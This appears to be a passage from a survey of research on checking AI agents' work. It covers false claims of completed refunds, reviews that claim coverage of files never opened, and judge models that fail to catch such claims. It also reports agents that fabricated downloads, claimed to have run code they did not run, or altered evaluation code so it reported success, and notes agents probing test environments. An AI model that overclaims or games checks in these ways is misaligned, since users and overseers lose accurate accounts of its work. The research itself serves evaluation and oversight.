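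A comparison can also miss temporary changes. If an agent shares a confidential folder with an outsider and withdraws access a minute later, the permissions may be the same in both snapshots, even though the outsider could have copied the files. *Task Success Is Not Enough* addresses this by collecting every successful change from the trajectory, including those the agent later reverses.

### The case for reading logs

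Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should always examine logs as well as results. Their term "log" covers the agent's trajectory, the instructions it received, and the grader's criteria and decision. They give three reasons. Shortcuts or faulty tasks may make a score too high or too low, a real ability may not carry over to a different setting, and a correct result may hide dangerous behaviour. For example, an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same result as one that never considers it.

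Researchers tested the approach on τ-bench's airline tasks with 13 models. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that better models failed more often than weaker ones. Judge models then read the logs, and the researchers checked each suspicious task by hand, finding faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. On average, agents passed 20.8% of all tasks and 40.0% of the tasks without faults in all five attempts, which implies a rate of about 1.6% for the faulty tasks. A database comparison would show that the agents' results differed from the target on those tasks, but not that the target was wrong.

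A second analysis used 13 of the sound tasks in which the customer presses the agent to break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. This is a less convincing argument for logs, because such a concession usually changes the database. Evaluators could have found much of the difference by sorting the database changes by type.

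Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections:

- **Developers should build better benchmarks instead.** Kirgis and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut, especially in long tasks.
- **Only results matter in practice.** They reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict future behaviour. If an agent succeeded through a shortcut, it may fail as soon as the setup changes.
- **Log analysis relies on judge models, which make mistakes too.** They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is easier than doing the whole task, and that evaluators can check the judge's labels against people's.

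The reply about judge models depends on how well they perform in each case, so evaluators need to compare the models' judgments with people's labels. Kirgis and colleagues recommend doing this on logs that the evaluators did not use to write the judge's instructions. Evaluators also need to know what they are looking for. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a practical guide, starts with choosing a purpose, such as finding out whether an agent can solve a problem or whether the evaluation worked as intended.

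### Records that the agent cannot simply fill in

A side effect is evidence that the agent did the task only if the agent cannot directly write the record used to grade it. The agent can affect the record by doing the task, but outside software should create the record as a result. For example, a grader should check the payment system's entry for a completed refund rather than a notes field where the agent can type "refund completed".

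The condition also applies to the grader's files. Kirgis and colleagues list, among other documented problems, agents that altered the evaluation code so that it reported success whatever they had done. ThinkingBox therefore gives the agent only the tools for its task and collects the final records through a separate channel that the agent cannot see. ClawsBench runs the agent under an account that cannot open the task files. These barriers matter in practice because all six models in the ClawsBench experiments probed the testing environment.

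Some database fields are closer to an agent's self-report than to a result of its work. In the quiet-room task, the agent must add the room request to the booking and set the support ticket's status to "solved" and its resolution to "modification-completed". The guest asked for the change to the booking, and the ticket is only the agent's statement that it made that change. If the grader checked only the ticket, an agent could pass by closing it without adding the request to the booking.

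## Agents that announce completed work, and judge models that believe them

An evaluator who has both an agent's report and the records that the agent should have changed can count how often the two disagree. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani collected 9,876 conversations from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They came from eight model families, among them Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark failed 1,730 of the conversations, and Advani sorted these by the agent's last message:

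- A false success claims a completed action, such as "your refund of $245 has been processed".
- An honest failure admits that the agent could not do the task, transfers the customer to a human, or still asks for permission to go ahead.
- An ambiguous message contains both kinds of wording, or neither.

| Domain | Conversations | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
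| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecoms | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The percentages are shares of the failures. Of all conversations, about one in ten in the airline and shop domains ended in a false success, compared with one in 270 in telecoms.

False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 but 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. Advani read Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning and found that it tended to include arguments that the requested action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

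### How Advani labelled the failures

A program assigned the labels by searching each closing message for phrases. "Successfully", "has been" and "all set" counted as claims of completion, while "I cannot", "unable to process" and "transferring you to a human" counted as admissions of failure. Advani then checked 200 of these labels against labels made by hand. The hand labels matched 92 of the 100 false successes and 91 of the 100 honest failures. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86.

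The program is therefore good at recognising a claim of completion. It is less reliable at identifying whether the claim is false, because it does not compare the claim with the tool calls. Suppose an agent cancels a ticket against policy and tells the customer that the ticket "has been cancelled". The program labels this a false success because the benchmark fails the run and the message contains a completion phrase, even though the agent did cancel the ticket.

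Some of the failures may also be mistakes by the benchmark. Im ran older agents on the same airline and shop domains, had two people label 120 of the 2,160 runs, and weighted the results to represent the full set. The benchmark failed 46.6% of the runs. Runs that it failed but people considered correctly handled made up an estimated 11.2% of the total, or about a quarter of the failures. The proportion may be different in Advani's data. Still, the 36% is best read as the share of failures in which the agent wrote as if it had finished. The share with literally false claims is probably lower.

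### AppWorld's status field

Advani also trained classifiers to detect false success from the text of a conversation. Since the labels came from the text too, a classifier could score well by relearning the program's list of phrases. AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated everyday apps, avoids this problem. When an agent finishes a task, it writes "success" or "fail" in a database status field, and the benchmark's tests check whether the task was done. If the agent wrote "success" but the tests fail, the run is a false success. This label doesn't depend on interpreting text, and the classifier for AppWorld sees only the sequence of calls the agent made to the apps.

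The AppWorld runs came from much older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder) and used four agent designs, two of which always write "success" when they finish. Advani excluded those two designs, along with runs that stopped without writing a status. Of the remaining 1,879 failures with an explicit claim, 1,425 (75.8%) were false successes. The figure is out of date as an estimate of how often agents falsely claim success, but it shows that false success is not an artifact of phrase matching.

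### Scoring a judge with AUROC

Companies that deploy agents usually have no answer key, so they often ask a judge model to read the trajectory and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested how well this works. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence level, and Advani combined the two into a suspicion score between 0 and 1. For example, "completed, 90% sure" became 0.1, and "not completed, 90% sure" became 0.9.

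The measure of quality was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one false success and one true success at random. AUROC is the probability that the false success has the higher suspicion score, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(s_false > s_true) + ½ · P(s_false = s_true)

If a judge scores two false successes 0.9 and 0.3 and two true successes 0.4 and 0.1, the false success has the higher score in three of the four pairings of a false success with a true one, so the AUROC is 0.75. A judge that guesses has an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUROC of 1. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold or on how common false successes are.

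### Judges against simple classifiers

Five judge models read a sample of about 300 τ²-bench conversations under five different prompts. One prompt contained the whole trajectory, one left out the closing message, and one left out everything the agent wrote to the customer. The other two asked the judge to work through a checklist or to go turn by turn. Three of the judges also saw the benchmark's specification of the task, including the actions the agent should have taken. These are the AUROCs for the prompts that varied what the judge could see:

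| Judge | Whole trajectory | No closing message | No agent messages | With task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | – |

No combination exceeded 0.65. The results with the task specification are the most surprising, because a judge that has the list of expected actions only needs to compare it with the tool calls.

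A classifier based on word and word-pair frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. On AppWorld, a similar classifier based on the agent's calls scored 0.95, while the best judge scored 0.54. Advani concludes that companies should use cheap classifiers to select conversations for human review and not rely on judge models as the main monitor.

The AppWorld comparison is weak evidence for this because all 200 runs the judges read were failures, half of them false successes and half honest failures. The judges had to decide whether the agent completed its task, and the right answer was always no. A perfect judge that was equally sure each time would give every run the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. The judges' 0.54 therefore doesn't show that they mistook false successes for real ones. The classifier's 0.95 measures how well it separates false successes from honest failures,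 not how well it separates failures from successes.

On τ²-bench, the classifier did separate false successes from true ones, but the way the program found false successes made this easier. It looked for claims of completion, so every false success contains one, while many true successes do not, because the right response is often a refusal. A classifier can therefore beat chance by recognising conversations that end in a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Two of the classifier's most useful features were "has been" and "successfully". Advani found that it did almost as well without the closing message, but the earlier text also shows whether an agent is about to announce a refund or refuse one. A fairer test would use only true successes that also end in a claim of completion.

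One of the headline comparisons is not like with like. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. The share of flagged conversations that really were false successes was 50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge. From these numbers one can work out how common false successes were in each test set:

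share of false successes = share flagged × share of flags that were right ÷ share found

This gives false-success rates of 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72 ≈ 7% for the classifier's set and 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13 ≈ 45% for the judge's. If 45% of a set are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of the set can find only 22% of them. The judge's 13% is poor, but much closer to that 22% limit than the comparison suggests. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.83 is better evidence.

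### Whether confident wording misleads the judges

Advani attributes the judges' errors to their trust in confident closing messages. In support, three of the judges gave suspicion scores that were 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on average, when the agent claimed completion than when it admitted failure. But an admission of failure is good evidence of failure, so a judge that raised its scores in response to admissions would show the same gap even if confident claims never misled it.

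Removing the closing message tests this more directly, because the judges should do much better without it if it causes most of their errors. The average AUROC of the five judges rose only from 0.53 to 0.56 without the closing message, and it was 0.54 when they saw none of the agent's messages to the customer. Confident wording can therefore explain only a small part of the problem in this experiment. However, *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewording an agent's reasoning without changing its actions can change a judge's verdict.

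Another possible explanation is that the judges could not tell from the tool calls whether the agent had done the right thing. Errors in the benchmark would also lower the judges' scores, because a judge that correctly passed a run would be marked wrong if the answer key was faulty.

### What happens to the classifiers when agents write differently

The classifiers learn which words and calls accompany false success in one setting, and those can change. Advani tested this in several ways:

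- **A new model.** When the training data left out one of the eight models, the classifier's average AUROC on that model was 0.91. It was lowest, at 0.85, for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the model with the most false successes.
- **A new domain.** Classifiers trained on airline conversations and tested on shop conversations, or the reverse, scored between 0.66 and 0.70.
- **A newer benchmark.** A classifier trained on conversations from the original τ-bench, with models from 2024, scored 0.73 on τ²-bench.

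The classifiers still work well on a new model in a familiar domain, but lose much of their advantage over the judges in a new domain. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier's score recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. A company would need to collect such examples for each product, and again when the agent's style changes.

In a small test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures so that they claimed success. The classifier changed its verdict on 10 of them. Advani counts this as a weakness, but the rewritten conversations were false successes, so the classifier was right to start flagging them. The test does not show what would happen if developers trained agents to write messages that the classifier accepts. A company could instruct its agent never to use the word "successfully", which would remove one of the classifier's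 best clues without making any report more accurate.

### The low rate in telecoms

The share of false successes may be so low in telecoms because the simulated customer can also operate the system there, and so can check whether a fix has worked. If the agent wrongly says the phone is working again, the customer can object, and the agent has to continue. This would reduce false claims at the end of a conversation even if the agent made just as many along the way.

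Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because τ²-bench has only one domain of this kind and it contained just 15 false successes. Other differences could explain the low rate. The labelling program counts a transfer to a human as an admission of failure, and some telecoms tasks require one. Some of the completion phrases it looks for also mention refunds, orders and reservations, which suit airlines and shops better than phone repairs. The kind of task seems to matter as well. In AppWorld, false successes ranged from 65.2% of failures in Amazon tasks to 94.5% in Spotify tasks.

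An experiment could separate these causes by running the same telecoms tasks twice, once with a customer who can check the result and once with one who cannot. It should count false claims throughout the conversation, not just in the last message. Researchers could also let some simulated airline customers look up their own bookings.

### Completion claims in browser and robot tasks

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, ran 519 tasks twice, once on a normal copy of a website and once on a copy with an added obstacle. One obstacle was a site that reported a change as saved without saving it. Six of the agents read the page as text. In 75% of their classified failures on the altered sites, they declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Of all the runs these agents declared finished,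 54% to 85% had failed, depending on the agent.

An agent that declares a run finished may be reporting a problem rather than claiming success. The rates also come from sites that the researchers deliberately made misleading, so they are likely to be higher than in ordinary use. The agents could have discovered that the changes were missing by checking the page again. The obstacles lowered people's first-attempt pass rate by 10 percentage points, compared with an average of 22.9 points for the six agents.

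In robot tasks, an agent can check its work by looking at the result through a camera. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested two programming agents on 30 simulated robot tasks, such as building a house from blocks to match a picture. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 ended 82.1% of its failed runs by claiming to have completed the task, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra did so in 70.9% of its failed runs.

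Both agents claimed completion in more than 90% of their runs, so the claim carried little information about whether the robot had done the task. The published rates imply that Claude Code succeeded in about 70% of its runs, and in 74% of those in which it claimed success. For Codex, the figures are 72% and 78%.

Bai and colleagues then showed the last camera images from 23 of the tasks to a judge that had not taken part in the run. The judge rejected 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had already received the same images, and the judge for Codex was the same model as the agent. This suggests that a separate check can help even without new evidence or a better model. However, a judge that rejected every claim would also reject 100% of the false ones, so a developer also needs to know how many true claims the judge rejects.

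Telling the agents when a single grasp or placement had failed helped less. In a test with 60 runs in each condition, the share of failed runs that ended in a claim of completion fell from 87.5% (14 of 16) to 81.2% (13 of 16), a difference of only one run.

The simulated household robots in *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) had less information. In 1,000 episodes, the agent saw only what was in front of it, was not told whether its actions had worked, and had to end with a report on the state of the task. GPT-5.4 gave a false report in 54.0% of its episodes, and Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did so in 69.9%. These are percentages of all episodes, so they can't be compared with the percentages of failed runs above. Across ten models, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress on the task, not even moving closer to the object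 it was looking for.

Some agents reached the goal but never reported success. InternVL3.5-38B, an openly available model, did this in 201 of the 399 episodes in which it reached the goal, continuing until it ran out of steps. An evaluator who counted only reports of success would have missed about half of the tasks it completed.

### What judges miss

Judges also pass many failed runs that involve no false statement. Im gave a GPT-4.1 mini judge the conversation and the tool log, but not the answer key. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed. When it judged the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so asking it again would not have exposed the errors. The human labellers found 11 runs in which the agent made a change that the policy forbade. The judge passed all 11, even when it had the policy. The strongest judge in the experiment passed six of them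 without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11, but it also failed most of the runs that people considered correct.

A judge can do much better when it is a capable model answering specific questions. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) used GPT-5.5, running in Codex, to decide whether agents had met the individual points of a rubric. The judge agreed with a person on about 96% of 941 decisions, roughly as often as two runs of the judge agreed with each other. The decisions came from one agent model on 50 tasks, so the result may not carry over to a judge that gives a single verdict on a long conversation.

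Judges also do better when they can inspect the environment. *AJ-Bench* compared judges that only read the trajectory with judges that could also use tools to search for information and inspect files, databases and office documents. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of passed runs that were real successes with the share of real successes that the judge passed. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The gains were largest for office documents, where the trajectory often shows little of how the page looks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, so a stronger model can make up for some of the missing access. These scores are all too low for a judge to replace a state check where one is possible.

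A judge can misread the evidence it sees even when the agent claims nothing. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), judges of phone tasks passed failed runs because the final screen resembled the right one, because the agent had done part of the task, or because they overlooked a condition such as "cheapest". They also failed successful runs when the screen did not show the change.

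Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured what a judge misses when it reads only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The experiment used a simulated support desk and started from runs that were correct by construction. A program then introduced one fault into a copy of each run, for example by issuing a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply exactly as it was. A small judge model, Qwen2.5 14B, flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault. This looks like partial success, but the judge flagged the correct originals just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

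discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

The result was zero for the faults that did not change the reply, because the judge read the same text both times. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

That judge was much worse at checking the reply. In another 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure correctly and then added an invented promise or claim, such as that it had also cancelled a subscription, when no tool result mentioned one. The judge caught one of the four invented sentences all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. In most of the runs it missed, it discussed the reply without comparing the invented sentence with what the agent had done.

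The faults in these tests were artificial, so Mohammadi also let a model act as the agent in 60 runs. A set of rules found faults in 13 of them, and the judge that checked every step caught six of those. In the other seven, the agent had only looked up the order, but its reply read as if it had resolved the problem.

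## Reviews that claim to cover files the agent never opened

An agent's trajectory can show whether it read the files it reviewed, which a comparison of records cannot do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a set of review tasks that uses trajectories to compare the files an agent read with the files it claimed to have read. In 409 of 1,140 runs, the agent claimed to have covered everything but had seen no distinctive text from at least one file.

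### How OverclaimBench measures a review

Each of the five tasks asks for a one-page brief on a large collection of files, in which the researchers planted defects:

| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The software stores and returns full card numbers |
| Security review of cloud infrastructure | 100 | 1 | The response to a fraud alarm is switched off |
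| Decision on releasing payments software | 221 | 4 | A batch function checks permission only for the first account |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof step is wrong |
| Work plan for a software team | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

An agent could finish any of these tasks. The tools worked, and the researchers checked that each collection fit in the context windows of the eight proprietary models. Those models ran in their makers' programming tools, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, while four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code. The prompts did not pressure the agent to cheat, and they asked it to explain how it had scoped its review.

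The measurement works as follows:

1. A program finds the lines in each file that appear in no other file of the collection.
2. After the run, it looks for those lines in the tool results. A file counts as touched if at least one of its unique lines appears there. Listing a file's name is not enough.
3. If the agent touched every file, the program records the review as complete.
4. If not, a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, receives the agent's final message, any saved report, and the list of touched and untouched files. It decides whether the agent admitted the gap, left it out, or explicitly claimed full coverage.

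The judge does not see the trajectory. It only has to interpret the agent's claim, because the program has already established which files the agent opened. This is an easier job than most of those in the previous section. The judge's labels are stable, though not necessarily right. When it labeled each incomplete review eight times, all eight labels agreed for 91.1% of the reviews. Most of the disagreements were over whether the agent had claimed full coverage or merely failed to mention the gap.

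The benchmark counts a file as touched if the agent saw even one line of it in a list of search results. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the unique lines. An agent that saw one line of each file and claimed to have read them all in full would not count as overclaiming, so the benchmark misses some false claims.

### What the agents claimed

Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). They explicitly claimed full coverage in 52.8% of those runs, did not disclose the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%.

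Some of the claims were far from the truth. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 touched 175 of the 221 files in the payments software and described its review as "not a sample". An agent can also mislead without writing anything false. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents, and it had read no part of 85 of the files. By contrast, Opus 5 reported in one proof review that it had read 74 proofs line by line, and named a group of 113 unread proofs as the main gap.

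A reviewer who has to write one page may sensibly search for likely problems and read only the relevant files. But the user needs to know that the other files were skipped, and in these tasks the user had asked. An agent that didn't mention the skipped files therefore failed to answer part of the request.

The models differed in how they misled the user:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed full coverage |
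|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |

In about three quarters of their incomplete reviews, both Grok 4.6 and Fable 5 failed to disclose that they had left files unopened. Grok 4.6 would still look much more honest than Fable 5 if an evaluator counted only explicit false claims.

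### Planted defects as a test of reading

The planted defects provide a second measure of what the agent did. A defect counts as read only if every line needed to identify it appeared in the tool results. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects they had read and 1.8% of the others.

An agent without tools could write a plausible security brief, with warnings about weak passwords and excessive permissions. It would have no way of knowing that one particular alarm was switched off. Unlike the invented advice to the bakery, a planted defect is specific to one set of files. Naming it is therefore good evidence that the agent read them. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence:

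odds of having read it, after a correct report = odds before × 0.832 / 0.018 ≈ odds before × 46

If an evaluator starts with a 50% probability that the agent read the lines, a correct report of the defect raises it to about 98%. A missed defect lowers it only to about 15%, because agents also overlook defects in lines they have read. These figures are based on averages over all the models and tasks, so the evidence from a particular defect may be stronger or weaker.

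Because a defect that an agent could guess would be useless for this purpose, Smyth and colleagues checked each one before the experiment. A model that saw only the relevant files had to report the defect, then stop reporting it when the researchers repaired the files. The repair test excludes warnings that a model would give about any software. If a defect depended on several files, the model also had to miss it whenever any one of them was absent.

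Planted defects expose large gaps in coverage better than small ones. Suppose a task has four defects in different files, and an agent reads a random share c of the files and reports each defect it has read with probability 0.832. The chance that it reports all four is roughly (0.832 × c)⁴. This is 48% for an agent that reads everything, 31% for one that reads 90% of the files, and 3% for one that reads half. Over several runs, an evaluator could easily distinguish the agent that reads half the files from the one that reads everything, but would need many more runs to distinguish the one that reads 90%. The list of touched files shows even a single omission, so it is the better check if the evaluator has the trajectory.

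However, a list of opened files cannot show whether the agent checked their contents. When the researchers gave a model a single defective proof, in some runs it approved the proof after restating the faulty step correctly. In those runs, it also claimed that every step had a justification, but the faulty step alone had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory. Only the missed defect shows that the model did not check the proof properly, since a log would just show that it had opened the file.

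Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file and 76.8% for agents that admitted a gap. So the false claim itself probably didn't cause the additional misses, and the mix of tasks also differed between these groups. But a false claim gives the user a reason to skip the check of the remaining files that an admission would have encouraged.

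### Reviews by several agents

Sub-agents could help with a review by dividing up the reading. Smyth and colleagues tested this with three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models on the same five tasks. They required the agent to delegate substantial parts of the work in half of 1,200 runs and forbade delegation in the other half. According to the logs, every agent complied. They counted a file as touched if the main agent or a sub-agent had seen one of its unique lines.

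| | Sub-agents forbidden | Sub-agents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Unique lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Incomplete reviews that claimed full coverage | 207 (60.5%) | 98 (50.3%) |
| Incomplete reviews that did not disclose the gap, including false claims | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |

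The agent did delegate work to sub-agents, and this improved the reviews. But when a review with sub-agents was still incomplete, the agent failed to disclose this 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Confirming that an agent delegated work therefore doesn't establish that its account of the work is true.

Smyth and colleagues conclude that sub-agents do not improve honesty. But the total number of misleading reports, which may matter more to a user, fell by a third, from 276 to 183. The increase from 80.7% to 93.8% is also hard to interpret because the two percentages describe different sets of incomplete reviews. Sub-agents may have completed many of the reviews in which the agent would otherwise have admitted a large gap, leaving mostly reviews with small gaps that were easier to overlook.

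A false claim of coverage may also begin with a sub-agent. If a sub-agent in Claude Code skips ten files and reports that it covered its folder, the main agent receives only that report and may repeat the claim. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The published rates do not show how often this happens. To find out, researchers could compare each sub-agent's final message with its tool calls, and then the main agent's report with those messages.

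### How far the rates apply

OverclaimBench has only five tasks, so its variety is limited even with 20 runs of each. The researchers developed the tasks by repeatedly testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They also made the collections large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaims. The rates therefore apply to long, demanding reviews, not to agents' work in general. Some of the tested models now have successors, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

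### Agents whose tools are broken

OverclaimBench tests agents on work they could have done, while *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu et al., December 2025) tests what agents report when they cannot do the work. The study gave 11 models 200 tasks, each with an obstacle such as a broken file reader, a missing download tool or a nonexistent document. An agent could pass by reporting the problem or saying that its answer was a guess.

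On average, the models answered without disclosing the problem in 62.5% of tasks with a broken file reader. When they were supposed to download a document that did not exist, they failed to report that it was missing in 60.7% of tasks. In 45.0%, they wrote a document themselves and saved it as if it were the download. A state check that only looked for a file with the right name would have passed those runs. To catch them, a check would need to compare the file's contents with the real document or, in this case, establish that no real document existed.

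The wording of the request greatly affected how often agents failed to disclose problems. Many tasks with unreadable or irrelevant files required an answer in a fixed format, such as one of several options, which left little room to report a problem. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, the rate of undisclosed failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual reduced the rate from 63.8% to 25.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, and from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi K2.

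### Reports from real coding sessions

Both experiments used tasks that researchers had designed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines sessions in which developers used agents for their own projects. It compares the claims in a sample of 435 work reports with the records of the preceding work. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. This percentage can't be compared directly with the 52.8% from OverclaimBench, which is a share of incomplete reviews and counts only one kind of false claim.

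Yang and colleagues examined what kinds of claims were wrong in a separate collection of cases where a developer had objected and the agent had admitted the error. Of 339 claims, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Only 13 (3.8%) were wrong about whether or when the agent had taken an action, or what that action had changed. Invented actions were therefore uncommon in this collection, although developers may be less likely to notice an invented action than a program that still doesn't work.

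More often, the agent had done some real work but concluded too much from it. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of an older version. Both logs contained a successful action of the right kind, so a grader that looked only for such an action would have accepted the reports. A grader must also check that the action applied to the right file, version or destination.

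Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim in a report with the earlier records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Given only a one-sentence request, the same model caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were right. These results are much better than those of the judges in Advani's experiment, but those judges were older models that had to give one verdict on a whole conversation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may share errors with the annotations they used to score it.

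The sessions came from public software projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, so the 37% may not apply to companies' private work. The figure could also be too low for the sample, because the total includes reports whose doubtful claims could not be settled from the records.

### From o3 to GPT-6 Astra

False reports of work attracted attention in April 2025, when the research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. According to a summary on SegmentFault, o3 often claimed to have run code it had not run. Asked for details, it said it had run the code outside ChatGPT on a 2021 MacBook Pro with 32 GB of memory and copied the numbers into its answer. This was recognisably false even without a log, because o3 has no laptop on which to run code.

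OpenAI later attributed o3's false claims to graders that had rewarded attempts that only looked successful. Smyth and colleagues recount that the company responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that this training worked better in some situations than in others. GPT-5, which had received such training, disclosed the problem every time a document did not exist. But it hid the failure in 62.5% of tasks with a broken file reader and 72.5% of those with a missing download tool.

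Results for the later GPT-5.6 models are also mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts about 30% fewer misrepresentations of completed work than with GPT-5.5, based on a simulation in which the new model rewrote the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. But it also describes an internal case in which GPT-5.6 Sol knowingly wrote a false claim in a research draft that an equation had been computed and verified. On OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models claimed full coverage in 48.4% of their incomplete reviews and failed to disclose the gap in 93.6%. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible evidently did not teach it to admit that it had left a possible task unfinished. The experiment doesn't show whether the training helped at all, because it included no comparable model without it.

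GPT-6 Astra appears to be better than Sol. In addition to the coding results in the first section, OpenAI tested both models on questions that required an unavailable search tool. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to omit that the tool was unavailable. In a simulation of 54,218 internal OpenAI coding tasks, a monitor flagged 13.6% of Astra's runs for minor misbehaviour, which includes overclaiming success, compared with 19.5% of Sol's. None of these tests measures whether Astra discloses unread files in a long review.

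A model that does well on one honesty test may do badly on another. When Anthropic asked models to summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features, Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time and Fable 5 only 4.6%, according to Digital Applied's (2026) analysis of the company's system card. Yet Fable 5 claimed full coverage in 74% of its incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. This may be because a failing test appears in the session record, whereas an unopened file leaves no error message. To notice the omission, an agent has to compare the files it opened with the full list.

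### Why models overclaim

Poor bookkeeping can't explain most false claims of a complete review. It could explain some, particularly when an agent misses a few files out of hundreds, but not a claim from an agent that opened one proof out of 240. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

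Smyth and colleagues propose two explanations that involve training. One is specification gaming, in which a model learns to satisfy an imperfect measure of success instead of doing what its developers wanted. A grader that sees only the final report might score a confident claim of full coverage above an honest account of a partial review, and training would then reward the false claim. Halstead and Westover make a related argument about o3-mini, which sometimes claimed to have done calculations exactly as instructed when its reasoning showed that it had not. They suggest that this may result from training in which the grader cannot see the reasoning.

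In goal misgeneralisation, the grader may never have rewarded a false report. If the training tasks were short enough for the model to finish every time, a model that learned to do the work and report it would have earned the same reward as one that learned to report that the work was complete. The difference would appear only later, on tasks so long that finishing them took much more effort than claiming to have finished.

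OpenAI's account of o3 is evidence of specification gaming, because the company identified graders that had rewarded the wrong thing. It is weaker evidence about the other models on OverclaimBench, because the developers of those models may have used different graders.

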